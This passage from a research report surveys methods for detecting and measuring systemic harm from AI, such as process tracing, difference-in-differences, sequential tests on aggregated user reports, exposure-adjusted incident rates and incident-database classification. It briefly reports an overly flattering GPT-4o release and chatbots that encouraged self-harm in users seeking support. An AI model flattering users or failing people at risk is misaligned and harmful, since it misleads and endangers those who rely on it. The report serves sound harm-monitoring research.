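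STPA produces a set of scenarios and safety requirements. It does not show that any scenario occurred or estimate the damage. The result also depends on who draws the diagram, because an analyst at Google might never list Turkish readers as stakeholders.

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, and asked for their first reactions to STPA and a related method. They did not test STPA on incidents. The interviews suggested that such methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Simon Mylius has since worked on applying STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to a staff profile from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

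Pathway modelling works forward from a danger to a possible harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) starts from published scenarios for six risks, including biological weapons and a gradual loss of human control. For each risk, Chin identifies a hazard, an event that turns it into harm, and a consequence, then draws the steps between them as a flowchart. In the loss-of-control scenario, AI systems with general abilities displace workers, who become unable to afford basic needs and lose their autonomy. The flowcharts help people see where they could intervene.

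Chin compares each pathway with a historical event but does not test it on an AI incident. For gradual loss of control, the event is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded within half an hour. The shift to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years.

A detailed pathway can seem more likely than it is. If a chain has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 33 percent chance. Chin gives one scenario for each risk and assigns no probabilities. Still, investigators can use a flowchart to see which intermediate changes to look for. If AI displaced many workers but their incomes held up, for example, Chin's gradual scenario would have stopped partway.

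### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to test a proposed chain of causes against the evidence from a single case. They start with two or more rival explanations and work out what traces each step would have left if it had happened. They search documents, dates and interviews for those traces, then judge which explanation fits best and how strongly the evidence supports it.

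In a 1997 guide to research methods, Stephen Van Evera distinguished "hoop" tests, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, from "smoking gun" tests, which strongly support an explanation that passes but barely weaken one that fails. If Google's update caused BirGün's losses, visits through Google should have fallen more than visits overall. The explanation passes this hoop test, because the newspaper's figures show that visits from Google News and Discover fell much more steeply than total traffic. A general loss of interest in the newspaper would probably have reduced both by similar amounts.

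An internal message ordering suppression would be conclusive evidence that it was deliberate. No such message is public, but that is only weak evidence of innocence because outsiders can't search Google's records.

The Dutch parliamentary inquiries in effect used process tracing on a real case. The "all or nothing" rule, for example, was older than the risk model, so the model can't have caused it. Process tracing can show that a cause contributed to a harm, but it is poor at measuring how much. Researchers may also notice only the traces they expect, so it helps to write down the tests before looking at the evidence. Since the conclusions vary in strength, a database of them would need to record how confident its editors are in each one.

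### Natural experiments

To measure an effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the failure. It helps to find a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some people or organisations but not others like them. The standard way to analyse one is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group.

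In this invented example, an AI system that ranks news begins to demote one group of sites by mistake:

| Monthly visits | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected sites | 10 million | 3 million | -7 million |
| Comparable sites | 10 million | 9 million | -1 million |
| Estimated effect | | | -6 million |

The affected sites lost 7 million visits a month, but the comparable sites lost 1 million without being demoted. The error therefore caused an estimated loss of 6 million monthly visits.

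The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the error. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe directly whether it holds, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

The comparison also fails if the error affects both groups. Suppose half a million of the first group's lost visits went to the comparable sites. Without them, the comparable sites would have fallen to 8.5 million visits, so the error's true effect on the first group is a loss of 5.5 million. If instead the error caused the comparable sites' entire loss, its true effect on the first group would be a loss of 7 million.

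The choice between absolute numbers and percentages also matters when the groups differ in size. If visits to the comparable sites had fallen from 20 to 18 million, subtracting their drop in visits from that of the affected sites would give an effect of 5 million visits. Subtracting the percentage drops instead would give 60 percent of the affected sites' traffic, or 6 million visits.

Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál measured the effect of Google closing Google News in Spain in December 2014 by comparing people who had used the service with similar people who had not. The closure reduced former users' news reading by about 20 percent and their page views on publishers' sites by about 10 percent, with the losses concentrated among small publishers. The closure was deliberate, not an AI failure, but the result supports the idea that small outlets depend more than large ones on Google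 for readers.

The sudden loss of an AI system can also serve as a natural experiment. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy at the end of March 2023 after the country's data protection authority intervened. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass internet blocks also rose.

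The Turkish case would suit this method because traffic fell twice, a few months apart. A rival explanation would have to account for both falls and for any recovery between them. Pro-government sites would make a poor comparison group if the updates affected them too, or if they gained the readers other outlets lost. Researchers could instead compare visits through Google with direct visits to the same outlet, although some readers who stopped seeing its articles on Google may have started visiting it directly.

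Many incidents lack the basic facts for such a study. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 865 had no reported date for the start of the harm, so they used the date in the database instead. Without a start date, it is hard to tell which changes came before the harm and which came after. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that universities can study natural experiments because they follow students through years of rule changes, while data on AI governance are too fragmented and the rules too new. The Italian study shows there are exceptions, at least for effects that appear within days.

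Slow effects are harder to isolate because people respond to them. If an outlet rewrites its headlines or the state offers it money, its later traffic reflects those responses as well as the original error. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, therefore wants analysts to go beyond claims like "this model caused that harm". Paz recommends structural causal models, which state how each factor is assumed to affect the others, and simulations of how people and companies might adapt. Simulations can reveal consequences nobody had considered, but their results follow from their assumptions and can't establish what happened in a particular case.

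### What to measure

All these comparisons need a measure of the outcome. Visits to a news site are easy to count, but a drop in visits shows only that people saw less of the site, not that they knew less. Shared knowledge and power each need several measures, and any of these can mislead.

| Effect | Indicator | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy of beliefs | Answers to factual questions, and how sure people are of them | Easy questions hide errors that many people share |
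| Knowledge | Speed of correction | Time from a false claim to its correction, and the share never corrected | People who saw the claim may never see the correction |
| Knowledge | Ability to tell real from fake | Share of real items people accept, minus share of fakes they accept | A test with only fakes rewards people who doubt everything |
| Power | Market share | Each company's share of users or revenue | People may simply prefer a better product |
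| Power | Cost and success of appeals | Time and money per appeal, and the share of wrong decisions reversed | People with good cases may never appeal |
| Power | Ability to switch provider | Time, cost and data lost in moving | Low rates of switching may mean that customers are satisfied |
| Power | Access to evidence | Share of requests answered, and how fully | An operator may release only harmless records |

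After a scandal, people may catch more fake videos because they have become more suspicious of all videos, without getting any better at telling real from fake. Suppose they accept 80 percent of real videos and 40 percent of fakes before the scandal, then 60 percent of real videos and 20 percent of fakes after it. The gap between the two rates is 40 points both times.

Appeal statistics can be just as misleading, because a high success rate can make an unfair system look fair. If an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, 50 people appeal and 45 win, the success rate is 90 percent, but 955 wrong decisions still stand. To discover this, someone has to review a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody challenged. The number of appeals also rises when an agency makes more decisions, so analysts need to adjust for the number of decisions, as Mengesha and colleagues adjust incident counts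 for exposure.

Researchers can't tell what caused a change in an indicator from the change alone. A company's market share might rise because an AI failure ruined a rival or because the rival raised its prices. To identify the cause, researchers need a comparison group or evidence from process tracing, as well as measurements from before the failure. Nobody knows in advance where a failure will occur, so someone has to collect those measurements routinely.

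### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers and governments routinely assess the society that will use a model as well as the model itself, because the same model may be more dangerous in a country with poor defences. The framework (SCAF) groups indicators under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond to a shock and recover from it, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures to reduce the risk.

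Gandhi and colleagues tried SCAF on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. They found, for example, that Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, and that only 15 percent of government bodies met the required cybersecurity standards in 2024. Some of the evidence was thin. For one indicator, they cited a B-minus that Claude, apparently Anthropic's chatbot, had given Australia against a NATO standard.

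The trial produced no overall score for Australia. Its results were hard to judge as good or bad without figures from other countries or a definition of adequate resilience. They also describe a single point in time, so they can't show whether anything changed after an incident.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts SCAF to companies that deploy AI agents and applies it to Microsoft's public documents. The adapted version assesses whether a company helps others withstand failures, for instance by giving customers tools to detect them. Public documents can show that Microsoft offers such tools, but not how many customers use them.

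Both trials relied on existing material, and nobody appears to have collected SCAF's indicators repeatedly or across several countries. The prototype also does not directly measure what people believe or their power to challenge an AI operator. Its closest indicators are AI literacy, the impartiality of the public service, and "democracy and peace". Gandhi and colleagues suggest extending SCAF to harms such as chronic over-reliance on AI. Extending it to the news supply would require regular figures on how many people each outlet reaches and how those people get there. If someone had published such figures for Turkey before October 2024, outsiders would not have had to rely on the outlets' own accounts of what they lost.

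## Detecting systemic harm from many small reports

A person refused a mortgage can't tell whether her case is part of a pattern, but a statistician could find out if many applicants reported their cases to one place. Jessica Dai and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a test for such patterns in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The test can show that a system harms one group more than others, but not whether a harm is becoming more common overall. Mengesha and colleagues try to answer that question using public data.

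### Comparing shares of reports with shares of people

Dai's team compare two numbers for each group of people: its share of everyone who dealt with the system, and its share of the reports. They then test whether the share of reports is larger by more than a chosen factor, which they call beta:

share of reports > beta × share of population

If beta is 1.75, a group that makes up 10 percent of loan applicants must supply more than 17.5 percent of the reports.

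A high share of reports doesn't prove that a group suffers more harm, because some groups may complain more readily. The team therefore consider each group's ratio of reports to actual harms, and assume a limit on how far any group's ratio can exceed the average. The two explanations for a high share of reports multiply together:

share of reports / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

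Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's ratio of reports to harms divided by the average ratio. If relative reporting is never above 1.25, a group whose share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population has a relative risk of at least 1.4 (1.75 / 1.25).

In this invented example, a bank has 10,000 applicants and wrongly refuses 1,000 of them:

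| | All applicants | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 1,000 (10%) | 140 (14%) |
| Reports | 200 | 35 |
| Reports per wrongful refusal | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The group makes up 10 percent of applicants but 17.5 percent of reports, because the bank wrongly refuses its members 1.4 times as often as average and they report 1.25 times as readily as average.

The person running the test can see the applicants and the reports but not the wrongful refusals, so she has to assume the limit of 1.25. If members of this group were actually 1.75 times as ready to report, the same 35 reports would be consistent with no extra harm.

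### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and waiting for a full year of them would delay a warning. But someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every new report is likely to get a false alarm eventually. Dai's team use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The team set this limit at 10 percent.

They tried three tests. The "strict" count test compares the number of reports from a group with a threshold that rises as reports come in. The "fast" count test uses a lower threshold, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports. The third test works like a series of bets against the idea that nothing is wrong.

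Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population and beta is 2. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the group supplies more than 20 percent of reports. Each report from the group multiplies her stake by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group supplies exactly 20 percent, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

so she can't expect her stake to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. If the group really supplies 40 percent of reports, the stake typically reaches 10 after about 32 reports. The team's version also adjusts the size of the bets as evidence comes in.

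Testing many groups creates another risk of false alarms. With 29 independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 95 percent. The team use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of groups. In the betting example, the stake must then reach 290 instead of 10, which takes about 80 reports. With 115 groups it must reach 1,150, which takes about 99 reports, so adding more groups requires few extra reports.

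Small groups are a bigger problem. If two groups are over-represented to the same degree, the tests will usually flag the larger one first, and they may take a long time to flag a small minority.

### Vaccine side effects

Dai's team first tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two US health agencies run. The team divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports from 2021 in their original order with beta set to 2.

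| Test | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast count | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Strict count | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

The numbers are totals for all groups up to the date of the alarm. Younger boys could not get the vaccine until May, which helps explain the later dates in the last column. Early case reports had already raised concern about myocarditis, but researchers confirmed the special risk to young men only in later studies, so the tests might have given a useful warning sooner.

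That conclusion relies partly on hindsight, since the team knew which side effect to look for. The order of the reports also helped. When the team shuffled them 100 times, the strict count test raised an alarm by the 100th report in only about 20 of the trials. Young men also get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so their large share of the reports showed researchers where to look but did not prove that the vaccine was the cause.

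### Mortgage refusals

The second trial used real decisions but simulated reports. Using 2019 data, the team divided about 183,000 applicants to three large American mortgage lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in the same national data.

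With beta at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on which applicants the team assumed would report. The groups it flagged first actually suffered harmful refusals 1.65 to 1.70 times as often as average. The fast count test needed 60 to 85 reports, and the strict one needed 1,065 to 2,002.

Raising beta makes the tests much slower. At 1.8, the betting test needed between 4,629 and about 16,000 reports to raise an alarm. The strict count test never raised one within 40,000 reports when the applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to report. The team therefore recommend starting with a low beta and raising it later, which their method allows.

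The simulations also show what can happen when the assumption about reporting is wrong. In one scenario, the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to report, and one group's ratio of reports to harms was 2.7 times the average. With beta at 1.6, the fast test flagged groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05. The test correctly identified groups that reported too often, but they had suffered hardly more harm than anyone else. This result may be a fluke, because the average relative risk was 1.47 with beta at 1.4 and 1.58 with beta at 1.8.

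### What the test would miss

A harm that affects everyone equally leaves no group over-represented in the reports. If a chatbot becomes twice as likely to mislead every user, the number of reports may double, but each group's share stays the same. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses the overly flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025, which seemed to affect users of all kinds. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. The examples were often funny or shocking, which helped them spread, and a duller failure might have gone unnoticed.

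Groups can also be based on things other than personal characteristics. Dai's team suggests grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, and an investigator could likewise group chatbot users by software version. A harmful version would then stand out while other people were still using an older one. In the Turkish case, the investigator could group news sites by country and test whether Turkish sites filed more than their share of complaints about lost traffic. That would show whether Turkish sites were harmed more than others, but not whether Google intended it.

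People also have to know that something went wrong, so a reader who believes a chatbot's false answer won't report it. If a small group suffers twice the average rate of harm but is only a third as likely to report each case, its share of reports will be about two thirds of its share of the population. The test will then miss one of the worst-affected groups.

The Dutch benefits scandal would have suited the test better. Parents knew that the tax authority had accused them, even if they didn't know why. The authority knew the nationalities of all applicants. A shared record of complaints could have shown that foreign citizens were over-represented, even while each parent saw only her own case.

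If a test can raise an alarm after 34 reports, a few dozen people could easily trigger it by filing false reports together. Dai and colleagues compare this to "review bombing", in which crowds post hostile reviews of a product. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone imposes a penalty.

Dai's team exclude databases such as the AI Incident Database, which collect one-off events involving many systems. Their method needs individual reports about one system and a population whose make-up is known. News stories provide neither. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* also points out that harms that build up slowly rarely produce an event to report.

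As of the June 2026 version of their paper, Dai and colleagues knew of no mainstream AI reporting system of the kind they propose. A company could run one for its own product and would have the usage figures, but it could ignore or hide the results. An outside group would be more independent, but it would usually lack those figures and steady funding. In 2020 and 2021, the nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. It found that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its software as a result.

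### Separating harm from exposure

To tell a real increase in danger from heavier use or more news coverage, Mengesha and colleagues begin by writing a precise "monitoring question" with four parts:

- Subject: who or what is at risk
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period to compare with another

One measure of harm from driverless cars is the number of crashes causing injury or property damage each year per million miles driven on American public roads. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles.

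The crash reports measure harm, and the distance driven measures exposure, or the opportunity for harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate the two separately and sort the evidence for each into four tiers. At the first tier, an analyst takes the number from an authoritative source, such as the official crash reports. At the second, she combines partial sources, as Mengesha and colleagues did for the distance driven. At the third, experts suggest a plausible range. At the fourth, she gives no estimate, because the experts can't agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. Confidence in the final result is only as high as confidence in the weaker estimate.

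Incident databases mainly provide a minimum in this method, since the true number of harms should be at least as large as the number on record. The analyst then places the two trends in a grid:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: investigate urgently | Concentrating: protect those still at risk |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

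If she can't establish both trends, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels describe direction, not size. Driverless cars count as "mitigating" although their crashes nearly doubled, and a "receding" harm may still be very large.

Comparing two periods removes some errors. If a database captures 1 percent of harms in both years, both totals will be far too low, but the trend will be correct. A change in coverage would distort the trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which also compares incidents with usage, warns that figures from AI companies partly reflect how much they spend on detection. A company that bans more accounts may have more abusers or better tools for finding them.

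### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example in Mengesha and colleagues' paper is the number of conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public source gives this number, so they combined several partial sources.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to all chatbots for both 2024 and 2025. They estimated that weekly users in the United States grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They used other OpenAI figures to estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 60 percent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

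| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of about 3, so harm per exposure fell to about 57% of its earlier level (1.7/3). The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but its conclusion that the rate fell is correct.

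The result is "mitigating", with medium confidence. To show how firm this result is, Mengesha and colleagues simulated many possible values, treating each harm estimate as accurate to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5. The simulations gave a weight of 59 percent to "mitigating", 32 percent to "unclassifiable" and 10 percent to "escalating".

Counting news-based records would have given a very different impression. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Some entries described safety tests or general warnings instead of individual cases.

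The totals in the table are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses on conversations it considered challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to all relevant conversations. The trend also depends almost entirely on one company. Companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may not have improved as much as ChatGPT.

Comparing whole years hides the fall in harm during 2025. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week had a bad response in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. The total for 2025 was still higher than for 2024 because most of that year's harm came before the new model arrived in August. The yearly increase would have misled someone deciding what to do in January 2026.

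### Questions the method could not answer

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify three of their other examples:

- AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms: in data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody has a full count of the attacks that failed.
- Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors: only a few cases a year reach the courts or the press, and nobody has a national count of searches by state and local police.
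- Investment scams that use deepfakes: complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but most did not mention AI, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

Deliberate harm is especially hard to classify because attackers don't publish their failures. For the same reason, it would be hard to estimate how often groups like the Pravda network try to plant false claims in chatbots. Abstaining from classifying a harm is still useful because it identifies the number that someone needs to collect.

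### A monitoring question about shared knowledge

An analyst might ask how many chatbot answers to questions about the news contain a major factual error each year. To compare 2025 with 2026, the analyst would need the total number of answers to such questions in each year and the share with major errors.

Part of the exposure figure is available. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly chatbot use for news rose from 7 to 10 percent, a factor of about 1.4. The number of questions each person asks is missing, and only the companies could supply it. The trend also varies by country, and Press Gazette reports that this use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

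The EBU found major accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers in mid-2025, but there is no comparable figure for 2026. If each user asks as many questions as before, the total number of wrong answers has fallen only if the error rate is now below 14 percent, which is possible. If the rate fell by about a quarter, as the rate of all significant problems did between the BBC tests that the EBU compares, it would be 14.5 percent and the total would hardly change.

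The worldwide trend is "mitigating" if the error rate has fallen, but it can't be classified without a new test. Repeating the EBU's test on current models with the same questions would show which way the rate has moved, although the questions broadcasters choose may be harder or easier than the ones people usually ask.

Even a complete count of wrong answers would not show how many people believed them. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news said they trust the news they get from them. Across 27 countries, 9 percent of all respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 percent, or a little under half of those users, said they always or often click through to the original source. People may overstate how often they check, and nobody knows whether they check the answers that are wrong.

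The question also leaves out whether many people receive the same error. An analyst could instead ask how many separate false claims each reached more than 100,000 users in a year, but only the companies have the records to answer that.

### A monitoring question about power

Social media companies use software to help decide which posts to remove and which accounts to suspend. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge these decisions, first with the company and then with an independent body. A monitoring question about power could be how many automated removals and suspensions in the EU each year are wrong but still stand.

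The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) supplies some of the numbers:

| Number needed | What exists |
|---|---|
| All automated decisions | Platforms must record their decisions, and whether software made them, in a public EU database |
| Appeals to the company | 165 million in two years, with no split by year or between human and automated decisions |
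| Successful appeals | 30 percent, or almost 50 million |
| Wrong decisions among the rejected appeals | Missing |
| Wrong decisions that nobody appealed | Missing |

The companies reversed nearly 50 million decisions. The remaining harm lies among the 115 million or so appeals they rejected and the decisions that users never challenged. The Commission says that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the companies' own terms, so in most cases the same company writes the rule, applies it and hears the first appeal.

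Independent reviews give a hint of the error rate. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that this independent body handled from April 2025 to March 2026. Where a company supplied the content, the centre disagreed with 52 percent of nearly 600 removals and 35 percent of fewer than 150 account suspensions. If 52 percent of all rejected appeals were wrongly rejected, about 60 million bad decisions would have remained in place, compared with about 1.2 million if the rate were 1 percent. People who take a case to an independent body probably have stronger cases than most, so the true rate could be far from 52 percent. It is best to withhold an estimate until somebody reviews a random sample of all decisions.

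The centre's growing caseload can't fill the gap. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but in between it began accepting cases about Instagram and account suspensions. Belgium sent more eligible disputes per person than any other EU country, so the test from *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* might flag Belgians as unusually badly treated. But the centre accepts forms in only seven languages, including all three of Belgium's official ones, so Belgians may just find it easier to complain.

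Dispute records give a good measure of one narrower aspect of power, which is how often companies fail to supply the evidence in eligible disputes. Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions, of which 72 percent were automatic rulings for the user because the company had not sent the content. For account suspensions, the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but had obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. The centre can publish the same figures every year so that outsiders can see whether access to evidence improves.

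Those automatic rulings are not proof of error, because nobody examined the content. Counting them as errors would raise the share of decisions overturned from 59 to 88 percent. The rulings are also not binding, so a user who wins may never get her account back, and the centre still lacks consistent data on whether companies carry them out.

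## What incident databases and company filings record

Complaints and appeals usually concern one company or service. For a wider view of what AI has damaged, outsiders rely mostly on public incident databases, which several groups maintain, and public filings in which American companies describe their risks to investors. Both contain much more about crashes and wrong answers than about damage to shared knowledge or shifts in power.

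### Three collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. Human editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event under one number. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions and found that 123 named contributors had sent 84 percent of them. Most contributors submit a case when they happen to read about it, so the reading habits of a small group strongly affect what the database contains.

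The database then held 1,460 incidents. Editors added 109 from February to April 2026, but Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that not all of them happened in those months.

The OECD's automated monitor uses a commercial service, Event Registry, to gather news from around the world and group articles about the same event. Language models then label each group an incident, a hazard or unrelated. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) reports that each entry took its headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

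Many of those entries are duplicates, because the software processes articles in four-day windows and may treat a lawsuit filed a month after an event as a new incident. It also picks up general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

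The third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also uses manual submission and review. Its definition of an incident, as quoted by Li and colleagues, begins with "a sudden known or unknown event". Taken literally, "sudden" excludes any harm that builds up over months or years.

Allmendinger and colleagues combined all three collections and removed duplicates and OECD entries that reported no actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About two thirds of these, 6,129, came only from the OECD's monitor. An analyst who uses only the human-edited collections will therefore miss most known incidents, but the monitor's data needs cleaning before use.

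### How the databases classify harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed a classification that separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is injury, loss or damage that someone can observe. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on a society's norms. In the Turkish case, the income that news sites lost would be tangible, while the public's loss of independent reporting would be intangible.

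The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database, say that annotators often can't tell whether an intangible harm occurred or only might have. Clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement but did not end it, partly because annotators have different cultural experiences. By the time of the 2024 paper, annotators had applied the scheme to 214 incidents.

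A broader classification comes from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sorts risks into seven domains and 24 narrower types. Language models have applied it to 988 entries, according to the AI Incident Database:

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
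| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms (combined) | 40 | 4% |

Counts for the narrower types show that the database rarely records damage to shared knowledge or concentration of power. The misinformation domain has two types: "false or misleading information" accounts for 105 of its 109 incidents, and "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" accounts for the other four. Concentration of power belongs to the socioeconomic domain, so it can account for at most 40 incidents. Disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns are better represented, with 84.

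Part of the shortage comes from the wording of the categories. The database's category for pollution of the information ecosystem covers highly personalised AI-generated misinformation that creates "filter bubbles". Google's demotion of Turkish news sites doesn't fit because it involved no misinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues used a wider definition, which requires that the shared information environment became worse "at scale". They put the Turkish case in this category, along with 64 of the other incidents they matched to company filings.

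The classification also gives each incident only one type. If a chatbot spreads a false claim that later appears in reference works, the classifying model must label the incident either "false information" or "pollution of the information ecosystem", and the first is the more obvious choice.

More recent charts from the MIT AI Risk Repository show the same two domains at the top. They classify about half of all incidents as intentional and list making deepfake videos as the most common purpose of the AI systems involved.

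These labels are only moderately reliable. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. After the team rewrote part of its instructions, one language model agreed with the experts' joint decisions at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. Ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts' agreement on severity is a low standard to match.

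A missing category can also make harms difficult to find. To study how AI had affected workers, Ledford used the OECD monitor's label for workers and found 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the articles for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", and read the results to identify 57 relevant cases. Someone looking for incidents that made decisions harder to contest would have to do the same work.

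### What editors find hard to record

Paeth and colleagues describe four difficulties that no database has fully solved. One is deciding when an incident starts and ends, as with the Dutch benefits scandal. Influence campaigns raise the same difficulty because they can change for years as they spread across countries. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a deepfake of Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, and another for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Anyone who counts both may count part of the same campaign twice, but the broader entry could itself cover thousands of separate posts.

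Editors also must handle many nearly identical events. A translation program can produce the same insulting error for many people. Car crash reports often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart, so a single entry covers an investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The number of entries is therefore a poor estimate of how many people suffered harm.

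Some harm is visible only in data from many people. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendations around the 2020 US presidential election. It is based on a 2022 study in which James Bisbee and colleagues collected the recommendations that about 360 Americans received. Each participant received roughly 400 recommendations, and those who most doubted the election's legitimacy were offered about eight more videos related to election fraud than those who doubted it least.

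No single viewer could have seen this pattern, and it is unclear whether any of them was harmed. Some may have ignored the videos, and others may already have believed what they heard. Paeth and colleagues consider the case a considerable danger to society, if one accepts that polarising political debate is harmful in itself. The database includes such cases, but its editors find them the hardest to analyse and compare.

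The remaining difficulty is missing information. Editors can't get some facts that exist, such as how a company had configured its model. Nobody can establish others, because the records are gone or because the facts depend on what would have happened without the AI. A legal duty to report could give editors the first kind of fact, but even a fully cooperative company couldn't supply the second.

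### Confidence labels and variants

A classification called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) records uncertainty about each incident. Annotators identify what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical fault probably caused the failure. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential", copy the relevant text from the news report and explain their choice. An analyst can then count only the known causes, and editors can change a potential cause to known when better evidence appears. By 2024 annotators had classified 188 incidents this way.

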